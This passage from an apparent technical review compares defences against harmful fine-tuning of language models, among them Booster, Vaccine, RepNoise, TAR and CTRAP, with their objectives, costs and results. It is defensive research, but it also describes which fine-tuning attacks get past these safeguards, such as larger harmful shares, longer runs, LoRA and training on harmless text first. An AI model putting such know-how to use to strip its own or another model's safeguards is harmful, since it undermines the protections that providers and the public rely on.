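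Booster did worse than plain SFT when it had 20 or fewer harmful examples, which suggests that the penalty made the model worse rather than just failing to help. One possible reason is repetition. Alignment takes 10,000 steps, so if each harmful batch has ten examples, training uses 100,000 harmful examples, counting repeats. The model sees each example 20 times if there are 5,000 distinct ones, but 5,000 times if there are only 20. The penalty can push harmful loss down, and once a model has memorized an answer, its loss and gradient on that answer are close to zero. Memorizing a few harmful answers would therefore be an easy way to make the penalty small. This idea is untested, and it doesn't explain why 50 examples, each repeated 2,000 times, worked so well.

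The number of safe examples appears to matter more. In an experiment on combining Booster with Vaccine, Huang and colleagues cut the alignment dataset from 5,000 examples to 500. Booster alone then had a harmful score of 26.60 under the default attack, compared with 8.30 with the full dataset. Its average over attacks with 500 to 2,500 fine-tuning examples rose from 23.34 to 45.08.

*Antibody* includes a replication that reduces the size of both of the defender's datasets together. The harmful set uses the same prompts as the safe set, so the two are always the same size. The model is again Llama2-7B, with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, but 20% of them are harmful, twice the default share in the Booster experiments. Each figure is an average over three runs.

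| Examples of each kind | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | Average harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.05 | 40.49 | 43.49 | 39.34 |
| 2,500 | 22.46 | 21.32 | 31.19 | 24.99 |
| 4,972 | 14.31 | 15.88 | 9.06 | 13.08 |

With 1,000 examples of each kind, Booster's average harmful score was three times as high as with the full set, and higher than the 31.60 that plain SFT averages on the same three tasks with the full set. Average fine-tune accuracy was 65.19% at both ends of the range, so again accuracy on the customer's task did not reveal the problem.

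These results are compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that 50 harmful examples were enough, because that test kept all 5,000 safe examples. Only the safe examples teach the model to refuse, and their number sets the length of training because an epoch is one pass over them. Reducing the harmful set to 50 leaves the number of steps at 10,000. In the replication, which uses batches of 16, reducing both sets to 1,000 would cut the steps from about 6,200 to about 1,250 if the number of epochs stayed at 20.

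Neither test separates the effect of fewer safe examples from the effect of less training. Training on 1,000 examples for 100 epochs instead of 20 would help separate them. If shorter training is the main cause, a provider with little data could compensate by training for more epochs.

The two evaluations also divide their data differently. Huang and colleagues say that the defender's harmful examples differ from the attacker's. According to *Antibody*, the BeaverTails subsets used in earlier work, including Booster's, overlap between alignment, attack and evaluation. Its own experiments therefore use three separate splits. Overlap is unlikely to explain why 50 harmful examples were enough, since few of them could also be among the attacker's 100. But it could have lowered the harmful scores in the original paper if some test prompts appeared in the alignment data.

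Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, object to requiring a harmful dataset, arguing that a provider cannot build one that represents attacks it cannot anticipate. Their alternative, the Bayesian Data Scheduler, acts during fine-tuning. Its safety data consist only of harmful prompts with safe answers. It learns a weight for each of the customer's examples, giving low weights to those that fit badly with the safety data.

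In Hu and colleagues' comparison on SST2, Booster's harmful score was 62.20 with 100 alignment examples and 8.10 with 1,500, while the Bayesian Data Scheduler stayed below 2 throughout. *Antibody* reports a much worse score for Booster, 22.46 with 2,500 examples, but its share of harmful data was twice as large. Hu and colleagues also list 8.30 for Booster with 1,000 examples, the same score Huang and colleagues published for 5,000. Much of Hu and colleagues' main comparison repeats figures from the Booster paper, so the 8.30 is probably copied too and shouldn't count as evidence that 1,000 examples are enough.

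Booster's success with 50 examples weakens the objection about quantity, but the provider still has to guess what kind of data an attacker will use. Hu and colleagues tested attacks that used harmful data from other sources. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Booster scored 18.20 against examples from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and 26.80 against RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts likely to draw toxic text from a model. Both are well above its 8.30 against BeaverTails examples.

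At 30% the order reversed, with scores of 19.50 and 28.40 for the unfamiliar sources and 40.60 for BeaverTails. Unfamiliar data thus seems to get past Booster in small amounts but does less additional damage in larger ones. These tests don't include an undefended model, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from a mismatch with Booster's training data and how much from the datasets themselves.

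### Time and memory

Both papers report the time taken to align Llama2-7B for 20 epochs on almost the same number of examples. The ratios in the table compare each method's alignment time with that of plain SFT in the same evaluation.

| Method | Hours, Booster evaluation | Ratio to SFT | Memory (GB) | Hours, Antibody evaluation | Ratio to SFT | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.54 | 1.0 | 49.33 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 53.68 |
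| Vaccine | 1.06 | 2.0 | 50.52 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 54.70 |
| Booster | 1.86 | 3.4 | 57.86 | 5.09 | 5.1 | 64.36 |
| RepNoise | 2.69 | 5.0 | 72.47 | – | – | – |
| Antibody | – | – | – | 5.81 | 5.8 | 64.55 |

Huang and colleagues attribute Booster's longer alignment time to its three gradient computations per step, but Booster took 3.4 times as long as SFT in their measurements and 5.1 times as long in the *Antibody* measurements. The hours depend on hardware and software, but differences in these should largely cancel out in the ratios.

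Vaccine, which disturbs the model's hidden activations and uses only safe answers, makes two passes per step and takes almost exactly twice as long as SFT in both evaluations. Passes over safe data therefore take the expected time, so Booster's extra time must come from its passes over harmful data or from the work around them. If one of Booster's three passes takes as long as an SFT step, each of the other two takes about 1.2 times as long in the Booster evaluation and about twice as long in the Antibody evaluation.

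Longer answers are a plausible cause, because a pass takes more time on more text, and a harmful answer may be a paragraph while a refusal may be only a sentence or two. Training code usually pads every example in a batch to the length of the longest one, so the replication's larger batches (16 examples instead of ten) would increase this effect. This explanation is a guess, since neither paper reports answer lengths, and differences in the code could also contribute. A provider estimating Booster's training time would do better to assume three to five times that of SFT than exactly three.

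Booster also used 8.53 GB more memory than SFT in the Booster paper's evaluation (about 17%) and 10.68 GB more in the replication (about 20%). Huang and colleagues attribute the increase to storing three gradients and a batch of harmful data. But with 16.8 million trainable weights at four bytes each, three LoRA gradients take up only about 0.2 GB. Most of the increase more likely comes from the intermediate results that the network keeps during a pass, which grow with the length of the answers. RepNoise, which trains the model's internal representations of harmful text to resemble random noise, needed 14.61 GB more memory than Booster and took 0.83 hours longer.

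The provider does this additional computation only once. Huang and colleagues measured 1.32 additional hours of alignment time for Booster, about as long as 13 fine-tuning jobs of 0.10 hours each. Even the 4.09 additional hours measured in the replication would be a small amount of time for a provider with thousands of customers.

Choosing *λ* and *α* takes extra time that these comparisons leave out. The two sensitivity tests cover 12 distinct configurations, one of which is plain SFT, and each configuration needs its own alignment run and then a test attack. At Huang and colleagues' reported times, this takes about 22 hours, roughly 12 times as long as the final alignment run. The search is needed only once per model, but a provider would have to repeat it for every new base model unless the old settings carried over.

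How much an alignment-stage defence saves over a fine-tuning-stage one depends on what the latter adds to each job. In both evaluations, Lisa's fine-tuning time equals that of SFT to two decimal places, although Huang and colleagues use it as an example of a defence whose overhead recurs with every request. Lisa adds only to memory use, which is 45.35 GB instead of 40.01 GB in the Booster evaluation and 53.87 GB instead of 40.10 GB in the Antibody one. On these figures, Booster would never make up its additional alignment time through shorter fine-tuning jobs than Lisa's, however many customers the provider had. Antibody, which also reweights the customer's examples during fine-tuning, adds 0.20 hours to the 0.26 hours each job would otherwise take.

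The Bayesian Data Scheduler doesn't simulate attacks, which Hu and colleagues say makes it more practical and efficient than Booster, but it moves work into every customer's job. At each fine-tuning step, it trains on a batch of safe examples as well as a batch of the customer's, then uses the updated model's loss on the customer's batch to adjust the weights. If this doubled the 0.10 hours that a job takes in Huang and colleagues' measurements, the extra time would equal Booster's 1.32 hours after about 13 jobs.

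Hu and colleagues also offer a version that trains a small 125-million-parameter network to assign the weights. In their tests, a network trained on SST2 reviews could weight unseen SST2 data and AGNEWS data without retraining, and harmful scores stayed below 3. A provider could reuse such a network across customers instead of learning new weights for every job.

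## Perturbing weights compared with perturbing embeddings

Booster simulates an attack by briefly changing the model's weights, whereas Vaccine disturbs the model's hidden activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. Papers on this subject usually call these hidden embeddings. RepNoise also works on activations, but on those that harmful text produces.

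### How harmful fine-tuning shifts activations

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) aligned Llama2-7B by SFT and then fine-tuned it on SST2 film reviews mixed with different shares of harmful data. Before and after fine-tuning, they ran the alignment data through the model and recorded the output of each attention layer. They call the distance between the two recordings harmful embedding drift. Both this drift and the alignment loss grew with the share of harmful data. They concluded that drift breaks the alignment, because the shifted activations may no longer carry the right information about the prompt.

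In one fine-tuning run, drift began to rise at about step 1,000 and the alignment loss at about step 1,500. That order fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A model computes its answers from its activations, so some drift must occur whenever its answers to the same prompts change, whatever the cause.

The Vaccine paper also traces drift back to the weights. An attention layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, so if fine-tuning changes *W* to *W* + Δ*W*, the output drifts by Δ*Wx*. Harmful perturbation is also a change in *W*, so both defences start from the same kind of weight change. Booster measures its effect on the harmful loss, while Vaccine prepares the model for its effect on the activations of safe data.

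### Vaccine's worst-case shift

Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing while a shift disturbs its activations. It minimizes, over the weights *w*, the quantity

max *f*_*ε*(*w*), taken over all shifts with ‖*ε*‖ ≤ *ρ*.

Here *f*_*ε*(*w*) is the alignment loss when training adds the shift *ε* to the activations. The shift has one part for each layer, and the provider sets a limit *ρ* in advance on the combined length of all the parts.

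Finding the exact worst shift would be expensive, so Vaccine uses a linear approximation. A small shift changes the alignment loss by about *ε* · ∇ₑ*f*, where ∇ₑ*f* is the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to the activations of all layers. Among shifts of length *ρ*, the one that points along this gradient raises the loss most:

*ε* = *ρ* ∇ₑ*f* / ‖∇ₑ*f*‖.

Suppose a model has two layers whose gradients have lengths 0.3 and 0.4, so the combined gradient has length 0.5. With *ρ* = 2, the shifts have lengths 1.2 and 1.6, and their combined length is 2. The layer that affects the loss more gets the larger shift, and the alignment loss rises by about 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 1.

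One training step works as follows:

1. Run a batch of safe examples through the model and compute the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to the activations.
2. Scale this gradient to length *ρ* to get the shift.
3. Run the same batch again with the shift added at every layer, and compute the gradient of the resulting loss with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights with that gradient and discard the shift.

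Vaccine takes two forward and backward passes per step, compared with one for SFT and three for Booster. It resembles sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for flat regions of a training loss by computing the gradient at the worst nearby weights, but Vaccine uses the worst nearby activations instead.

Substituting the worst shift into the linear approximation shows that Vaccine approximately minimizes *f*(*w*) + *ρ*‖∇ₑ*f*(*w*)‖. For a small inner step, Booster approximately minimizes *f*(*w*) + *λα*‖∇*h*(*w*)‖. Both add a multiple of a gradient's length to the alignment loss. Vaccine uses the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to activations, while Booster uses the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to weights.

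Vaccine's two terms can shrink together because the alignment loss has a small gradient near its minimum, whereas Booster's terms can conflict. But Vaccine's objective contains no harmful loss, so nothing in it directly makes harmful answers harder to learn.

The direction of the shift matters a great deal. In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues compared the gradient-based shift with random Gaussian noise on SST2. A gradient-based shift with *ρ* = 2 gave a harmful score of 49.00 and a fine-tune accuracy of 93.60%, while noise with a variance of 0.005 gave 56.00 and 73.80%. Much stronger noise lowered the harmful score to 16.60 but cut accuracy to 46.60%, which is no better than guessing on a task with two possible answers.

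A larger *ρ* protects better but reduces accuracy more. Raising it from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.40 to 44.20 and accuracy from 94.40% to 89.00%. With the stronger shift, the alignment loss was higher at the start of fine-tuning (0.0077 compared with 0.0040) but much lower at the end (0.0089 compared with 0.0437), so the model forgot far less of the alignment data.

These harmful scores are all high. In the same paper, a model aligned by plain SFT scored 48.60 after fine-tuning on only ordinary data, whereas the corresponding score in Booster's evaluation was 1.3. The paper also lists a Vaccine model with a harmful score of 43.80 and very low task accuracy, which appears to be the aligned model before any customer training. Fine-tuning with 10% harmful data raised its score to 48.20, while the SFT model scored 55.20 after the same fine-tuning. Much of the difference between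 the two methods may therefore come from how well each model learned to refuse before fine-tuning. The test used 500 prompts, so the seven-point gap is only a little outside sampling error.

### Restricting the shift to some layers

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, tested whether every layer needs to be perturbed. They varied how many of Llama2-7B's layers they perturbed, counting from the first. The harmful score after the attack was lowest, at 14.60, with about 20 perturbed layers, and rose to 23.75 with all 32. They also found that the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to each layer's activations was relatively small in the last ten layers.

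Their method, T-Vaccine, uses that gradient to choose layers. It computes the gradient's length at each layer on a batch of harmful data and converts the lengths into probabilities, so that layers with larger harmful gradients are more likely to be picked. At each step it draws eight layers using these probabilities, perturbs and trains them, and freezes the rest. It recalculates the probabilities at regular intervals.

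Across attacks with 0 to 40% harmful data, T-Vaccine's harmful score averaged 19.76, compared with 27.95 for Vaccine and 39.49 for SFT. Its average accuracy was 91.96%, close to Vaccine's 91.56% but below SFT's 94.44%. Freezing layers also cut memory use during alignment from 34.25 GB to 23.45 GB, so a provider can align a 7-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB consumer graphics card.

T-Vaccine's advantage over Vaccine depends on the model. On Gemma-2-2B, T-Vaccine scored 25.55 and Vaccine 34.13 under the default attack, but on Qwen2-7B they scored 2.40 and 2.70, and plain SFT scored 2.59. In the main comparison, T-Vaccine both perturbs fewer layers and trains fewer layers per step than Vaccine, so freezing layers may account for part of the gain.

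Vaccine has the advantage of needing no harmful answers. T-Vaccine does need them, but only to rank the layers, and Liu and colleagues used just 200 harmful examples. Booster's simulated step already favours some layers in a similar way, because it divides the whole harmful gradient by its overall length and so moves weights with larger harmful gradients further.

### RepNoise and the activations of harmful text

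Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that ordinary safety training hides harmful abilities without removing them, so fine-tuning can recover them quickly. Their method, RepNoise, tries to destroy the information behind those abilities. It assumes the attacker has the weights, so the defender can do nothing after release.

Its loss has three parts:

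ℓ_stability + *α* ℓ_noise − *β* ℓ_ascent.

The stability term keeps the model useful. It is the loss on harmless answers, which in these experiments include refusals. The ascent term is the harmful loss, which training subtracts and so pushes up. The noise term measures how far the activations of harmful text are from Gaussian noise, using a statistic that compares two sets of samples. Here *α* is a weight, not Booster's inner step size.

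The noise term is based on an argument from information theory. Later layers can use only the information that earlier layers pass on. If the activations looked like the same noise for every harmful text, they would contain no information about the text, and later layers could not use them to predict its next word. Raising the harmful loss alone doesn't remove this information, because the model can make harmful answers unlikely in its last layers while its earlier activations still contain everything needed to produce them.

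Each RepNoise training step takes one pass over a harmless batch and one over a harmful batch. The noise and ascent terms need a separate calculation at every layer, which probably explains why RepNoise took longer than Booster in Booster's evaluation despite using fewer passes. Rosati and colleagues take the logarithm of the ascent term because it can otherwise grow until it dominates the loss. Training also requires pairs of safe and harmful answers to the same question, so that it can skip the words the two answers share.

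The result was tested with purely harmful attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had already aligned. The attacks used 1,000 or 10,000 examples at three learning rates. A classifier rated the answers from 0 to 1, a different scale from the harmful score.

| Defence | Weakest attack | Other five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Vaccine, *ρ* = 1 | 0.28 | 0.70–0.76 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.26 | 0.64–0.77 |
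| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.10–0.13 |

The noise term accounted for nearly all of the difference. In this comparison, the defence trained on the same examples the attacker later used, which favours the defence. A separate test with unseen examples from the same dataset gave almost equal scores, between 0.08 and 0.12, so memorizing particular examples does not explain the result.

Freezing different layers during RepNoise training showed which ones the defence depended on. With the earliest layers frozen, the defence had no effect, and the attacked model scored 0.72 or 0.73. With layers 20 to 31 frozen, the scores stayed between 0.10 and 0.13. This agrees with T-Vaccine's finding that the last dozen layers contribute little, although the two defences work very differently. However, freezing only the last layer let one of the three attacks reach 0.67, which does not fit the pattern.

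RepNoise fared much worse in Booster's evaluation, where its harmful score on SST2 after the default attack was 32.10, compared with 33.70 for plain SFT. The evaluations differ in their models, training schedules and attacks, so no single cause is obvious. One possible cause is the starting point, since one evaluation used a chat model with existing refusals and the other used a pre-trained model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared defences under a common protocol in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* and found that their effectiveness depends jointly on the model's architecture and on whether it was already aligned.

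### What each defence should protect against

The table compares the methods, including two hybrids of Vaccine and Booster. A pass means one forward and one backward run over a batch.

| Defence | Where it acts | Data it needs | What training asks for | Passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Activations of safe data | Safe answers | Refusals that survive the worst shift | 2 |
| T-Vaccine | The same, in sampled layers | Safe answers, a few harmful ones | The same | 2, plus occasional layer ranking |
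| RepNoise | Activations of harmful data | Paired safe and harmful answers | Activations that resemble noise | 2 |
| Booster | Weights | Safe and harmful answers | A small drop in harmful loss after a harmful step | 3 |
| Vaccine+Booster, VaccineBooster | Activations of safe data, and weights | Safe and harmful answers | Both of Vaccine's and Booster's aims | 4 |

Vaccine should help against any training that modestly shifts the activations of safe data. The shift could come from harmful data the provider didn't anticipate, or from ordinary data that weakens refusals. Booster's penalty covers neither case directly, since it measures only how much a step on the provider's own harmful examples would lower the harmful loss.

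The protection should run out once the activations move further than *ρ*, because training never prepared the model for larger shifts. Tests by Rosati and colleagues match this prediction. Vaccine lowered harmfulness under the weakest attack but not under the stronger ones, and raising *ρ* to 10 did not help. A larger *ρ* also reduces accuracy, as the Vaccine paper's own results show.

Some of Vaccine's training may be unnecessary, because it also teaches the model to withstand shifts in a layer's outputs that fine-tuning could never cause. Suppose a layer has one weight and two safe prompts give it the inputs 1 and −1. Raising the weight by 0.1 shifts the outputs by 0.1 and −0.1. Vaccine chooses a shift for each prompt separately, so it might move both outputs by 0.1, which no change to the weight could do. Booster's simulated step changes the weights themselves, so it produces only shifts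 that training could cause.

Booster should work best when the attacker's harmful examples resemble the provider's and make up a small part of the data. It does not measure whether the model still refuses after the simulated step, because the penalty depends only on the harmful loss and the alignment loss is computed only at the undisturbed weights. The penalty would therefore not cover a training run that removed refusals in some way other than lowering the harmful loss. Fine-tuning on SST2 alone is too mild to test this.

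The case for RepNoise is strongest against an attacker who uses only harmful data, since it is designed to leave nothing for that data to recover. But it can remove only the information that its harmful examples bring out. Rosati and colleagues found that it held up against categories of harm withheld from training when the examples came from BeaverTails, but failed against HEX-PHI, a different set of harmful questions. They also report that higher learning rates and more data can defeat it, and that its results are sensitive to the choice of settings.

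### Vaccine and Booster in one training run

Vaccine's objective leaves out the harmful loss, and Booster's leaves out the disturbed alignment loss, so it is natural to combine them. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues do this by replacing the alignment loss in Booster's objective with Vaccine's disturbed version and keeping the penalty unchanged. The penalty doesn't contain the shift *ε*, so the worst shift is the one Vaccine would choose. Each step computes the shift, the alignment gradient under that shift, and Booster's two harmful gradients.

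They tested the combination, Vaccine+Booster, with only 500 alignment examples and varied the total number of fine-tuning examples.

| Fine-tuning examples | Vaccine | Booster | Vaccine+Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.70 | 12.20 | 6.00 |
| 1,000 | 60.20 | 26.60 | 23.80 |
| 1,500 | 72.20 | 47.50 | 44.40 |
| 2,000 | 74.80 | 67.30 | 63.10 |
| 2,500 | 75.70 | 71.80 | 68.70 |
| Average harmful score | 62.12 | 45.08 | 41.20 |
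| Average fine-tune accuracy | 93.83 | 94.13 | 93.39 |

The combination has the lowest harmful score in every row, 2.8 to 6.2 points below Booster alone, and loses 0.74 points of accuracy on average. A three-point gap in one row would be close to sampling error. Five gaps in the same direction are more convincing, but the alignment happens before the fine-tuning data varies, so the rows probably share the same three aligned models. If they do, one lucky alignment run would improve all five results.

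Booster provides most of the protection when the two methods are combined. Adding it to Vaccine lowers the average harmful score by 20.92 points, while adding Vaccine to Booster lowers it by 3.88. More safe data helps Booster far more than Vaccine's extra pass does, since using the full alignment dataset cuts Booster's average by about half. The published comparison doesn't include the combination with the full dataset, so Vaccine's contribution there is unknown.

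The extra pass is over safe data, so it would lengthen alignment by about the time plain SFT takes. For a provider short of safe examples, that is a modest, one-time increase in training time for a small improvement.

### VaccineBooster

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, built a similar hybrid, VaccineBooster, and asked whether its two parts protect different things. Each step takes four passes. It first computes Booster's two harmful gradients and restores the weights, then makes Vaccine's two passes over the safe batch and adds the results together. The paper describes the extra memory as modest because the code perturbs and restores the weights without keeping a second copy.

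They aligned Llama-2-7B for three epochs on 5,000 safe examples and attacked it with 500 examples, all of them harmful. They then asked each model ten harmful questions and counted a refusal whenever the answer contained a phrase such as "I cannot". OpenAI's moderation service also rated each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores for safer text.

| Defence | Moderation score after attack | Refusals before attack | Refusals after attack |
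|---|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 0.315 | 100% | 20% |
| Vaccine alone | 0.411 | 100% | 30% |
| Booster alone | 0.401 | 100% | 50% |

The hybrid produced the safest text by moderation score but refused least often. Akram and colleagues suggest that perturbing activations mainly changes what the model writes, while Booster's penalty mainly preserves its tendency to refuse. The two measures can differ because an answer that complies vaguely or changes the subject, without using any of the listed refusal phrases, counts as a failure to refuse but may still get a low moderation score.

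With ten questions, refusal rates of 50% and 20% mean five refusals and two. Akram and colleagues calculate that this difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.35), and that a 50% rate from ten answers is compatible with a true rate between 24% and 76%. They ran each configuration once, without fixing the random seed. When they trained the same hybrid a second time, it refused 40% of the questions instead of 20%, almost as many as Booster alone. Its moderation score changed less, from 0.315 to 0.329.

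The penalty strength raises a further doubt, which the paper does not discuss. VaccineBooster uses *λ* = 0.001, while Booster's default is 5. In Booster's own tests, with the same inner step size, a *λ* of 0.1 gave only a little protection. At a hundredth of that value, the Booster-only model was probably close to plain SFT, and the hybrid was probably close to Vaccine alone. The experiment included no undefended model to confirm this. If it is right, the 50% refusal rate is weak evidence about Booster, and the gap of 0.096 between the moderation scores of the hybrid and Vaccine alone mostly reflects variation between runs.

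The Vaccine half of VaccineBooster also differs from the original. Vaccine caps the combined length of the shifts over all layers at *ρ*, but VaccineBooster gives every layer a shift of length *ρ*, so its default of *ρ* = 2 produces a combined shift of about 11.3 in a 32-layer model. When Akram and colleagues varied *ρ*, the moderation score stayed between 0.329 and 0.352 for values up to 2 and dropped to 0.221 at 4. The evidence that stronger shifts produce safer text therefore comes mainly from one setting and ten answers.

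The attack also used only harmful examples, the case where Booster's penalty should help least. A fairer test of the two mechanisms would use Booster's default *λ*, mixed fine-tuning data, an undefended baseline and more questions. Akram and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a 50% refusal rate from a 20% one would take about 40 questions per model, and distinguishing 50% from 40% would take several hundred.

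## Other objectives built on a simulated harmful step

Booster's penalty measures how far harmful loss falls after one simulated harmful step. Several other defences also simulate a harmful step but measure something else at the resulting weights. Depending on that measure, an attacker may end up with a model that still works but learns harmful material slowly, or with one that breaks.

### TAR's longer simulated attacks

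TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) protects models whose weights anyone can download. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues designed it against an attacker who can fine-tune for hundreds of steps but cannot use a large fraction of the original pre-training compute (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). They built one version that blocks knowledge useful for weapons and another that protects refusals.

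Both versions minimize

*λ*_TR × average of *L*(attack(*w*)) + *λ*_retain × *R*(*w*).

Here attack(*w*) is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning run of up to 64 steps, and the average is over several such runs. The tamper-resistance loss, *L*, is low when the model is still safe at those weights. The retain loss, *R*, preserves general ability. It is the sum of the ordinary language-modelling loss on harmless text and a term that keeps the model's hidden activations close to their starting values.

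TAR computes its gradient with the same shortcut as Booster, treating the move to the attacked weights as fixed. Running a separate attack of every length would take too much compute, so TAR runs one long attack and measures *L* at points along it, for example after every fourth step. One update then takes 64 gradients for the attack and about 16 for the defence, whereas Booster needs three in total. Tamirisa and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way on eight 80 GB graphics cards.

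TAR trains its simulated attack on 80% of the harmful text and measures *L* on the other 20%. Booster has to use one batch for both because it subtracts one gradient from the other, but TAR can use held-out text, which earlier work on meta-learning found to perform better.

### Why TAR maximizes entropy

Huang and colleagues compare the two methods by reducing TAR to a single simulated step:

TAR, simplified: *f̃*(*w*) − *λh*(*w* − *α*∇*h*(*w*))

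Booster: *f*(*w*) + *λ* [ *h*(*w*) − *h*(*w* − *α*∇*h*(*w*)/‖∇*h*(*w*)‖) ]

In the TAR formula, *f̃* is the retain loss and *h* is the entropy of the model's predictions on harmful data, whereas Booster's *h* is the usual harmful loss. TAR also lacks the term *h*(*w*), which Booster measures before the simulated step. If harmful loss rises by the same amount before and after the step, Booster's penalty does not change, but an objective with only the term measured after the step improves.

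Huang and colleagues tried an objective of this kind with the ordinary harmful loss in place of entropy. Training became very unstable, with harmful loss exploding and the model eventually repeating a single word whatever the prompt. They chose Booster's formulation to avoid this.

The earlier toy model of refusal, with one weight and two possible tokens, shows why the loss has no natural stopping point. At *w* = −2 its harmful loss is 2.13. With *λ* = 5, *α* = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.5, one update on −*λh*(*w* − *α*∇*h*(*w*)), ignoring the alignment loss, moves the weight to −4.18 and doubles the harmful loss to about 4.2. Ten more updates raise it to about 29, and each further update adds about 2.5. In the toy model this only makes the refusal firmer. In a language model, harmful answers consist mostly of ordinary words, so pushing their probabilities down without limit probably damages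 everything else the model writes.

Tamirisa and colleagues also report that maximizing the attacker's loss can make training diverge. When they tested a version that capped the loss, the model learned to raise the loss sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss stayed low at later steps, so an attacker would only have to train slightly longer.

Their weapons-knowledge version maximizes entropy instead. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Its maximum is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 11.8 for Llama 3's 128,000 or so tokens. At that maximum, every token is equally likely, so the attacker's loss is also about 11.8 for any target text. A model that always repeats one word has almost no entropy, so this objective penalizes the collapse that Huang and colleagues saw. Huang and colleagues' failed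 experiment is evidence against maximizing the ordinary loss, but not against TAR.

In one test attack of 1,000 steps, far longer than the simulated ones, the attacker's loss on biology text never fell below 7. Tamirisa and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps. Longer simulations kept the loss high for longer, which suggests that simulating a single step, as Booster does, prepares a model poorly for a long attack.

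### What TAR protects and what it costs

TAR starts from a model that already has some safeguard, then adds the simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the two parts separately on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where random guessing scores 25%. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad academic test, leaving out the subjects related to biology. The scores after attack are averages over 26 kinds of fine-tuning.

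| Version | General knowledge | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both (TAR) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The initial safeguard hides the knowledge, and the simulated attacks make it hard to recover. Without the initial safeguard, the model answers 47.3% of the questions correctly before an attack and fewer after one, because *L* covers only the weights after an attack. Other methods that measure only the trial weights also need something to make the model safe before any attack, such as the alignment loss in Booster.

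TAR's protection lowered the model's general-knowledge score by 12.6 points. Lowering *λ*_TR from 4 to 1 recovered 7.8 of those points but raised the biosecurity score after attack to 39.9. Ordinary fine-tuning still worked. Training the protected model on economics text raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1.

The refusal version is closer to Booster's purpose, but its results are much weaker. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that rewards a model for making a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. The simulated attack trains on harmful answers, and the DPO loss then measures how strongly the model still favours refusal. Averaged over five kinds of attack, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original model. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation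 test marked out of ten, fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

TAR's protection also depends on which attacks the defender simulates. An early version failed when an attacker trained on harmless text before switching to biology text, with a post-attack score of 58.7. Adding that pattern to the simulations cut the score to 29.7. Tamirisa and colleagues found that protection still varied against LoRA-style fine-tuning and some unfamiliar learning rates. This is a serious gap because LoRA is the usual way to fine-tune with limited compute.

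### CTRAP's collapse trap

*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the breakdown that Huang and colleagues tried to avoid in Booster into a defence. It is meant to produce a model that works normally until someone fine-tunes it on harmful data, and then loses its ability to use language.

They argue that removing harmful knowledge is not enough, because a capable model quickly relearns it. They tested this on Llama2-7B models that had gone through RepNoise or Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a method that trains a model away from harmful answers. Both defences initially slowed an attack with 500 harmful examples, but after about 400 steps the harmful losses were close to those of an undefended model.

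CTRAP minimizes

*f*(*w*) + *λ c*(*w* − *α*∇*h*(*w*)).

The collapse loss, *c*, is the average negative log-probability of one fixed token, such as "error", at every position in a set of ordinary conversations. It is low when the model produces that token regardless of context. The alignment data in *f* includes refusals and 5,000 of the same ordinary conversations, so the model has to reply normally at its actual weights and should collapse only at the trial weights.

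For a small step,

*c*(*w* − *α*∇*h*(*w*)) ≈ *c*(*w*) − *α* ∇*c*(*w*) · ∇*h*(*w*).

Normal replies keep the collapse loss *c*(*w*) high, so training has to make the last product large. The product is large when the direction that lowers harmful loss also lowers the collapse loss. An attacker who follows the harmful gradient then moves the model towards "error" with each step.

Yi and colleagues attacked Gemma2-9B with purely harmful data. The harmful scores below come from a moderation model that judged each question together with its answer.

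| Harmful examples | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.1 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 58.2 | 65.5 |
| Booster | 4.0 | 16.4 | 47.1 | 60.8 | 66.9 |
| CTRAP | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 11.3 |

Booster gives no protection here beyond 200 examples, which is consistent with the earlier argument that its penalty helps most when ordinary examples make up most of each batch. In attacks that mixed 5% to 25% harmful data with SST2 film reviews, CTRAP's average was well below Booster's on Gemma2-9B (2.1 against 10.2). The difference was small on Qwen2-7B (1.3 against 2.7), and CTRAP was slightly worse on Llama2-7B (3.6 against 3.1). The evidence for preferring collapse to Booster's penalty therefore comes mainly from all-harmful attacks.

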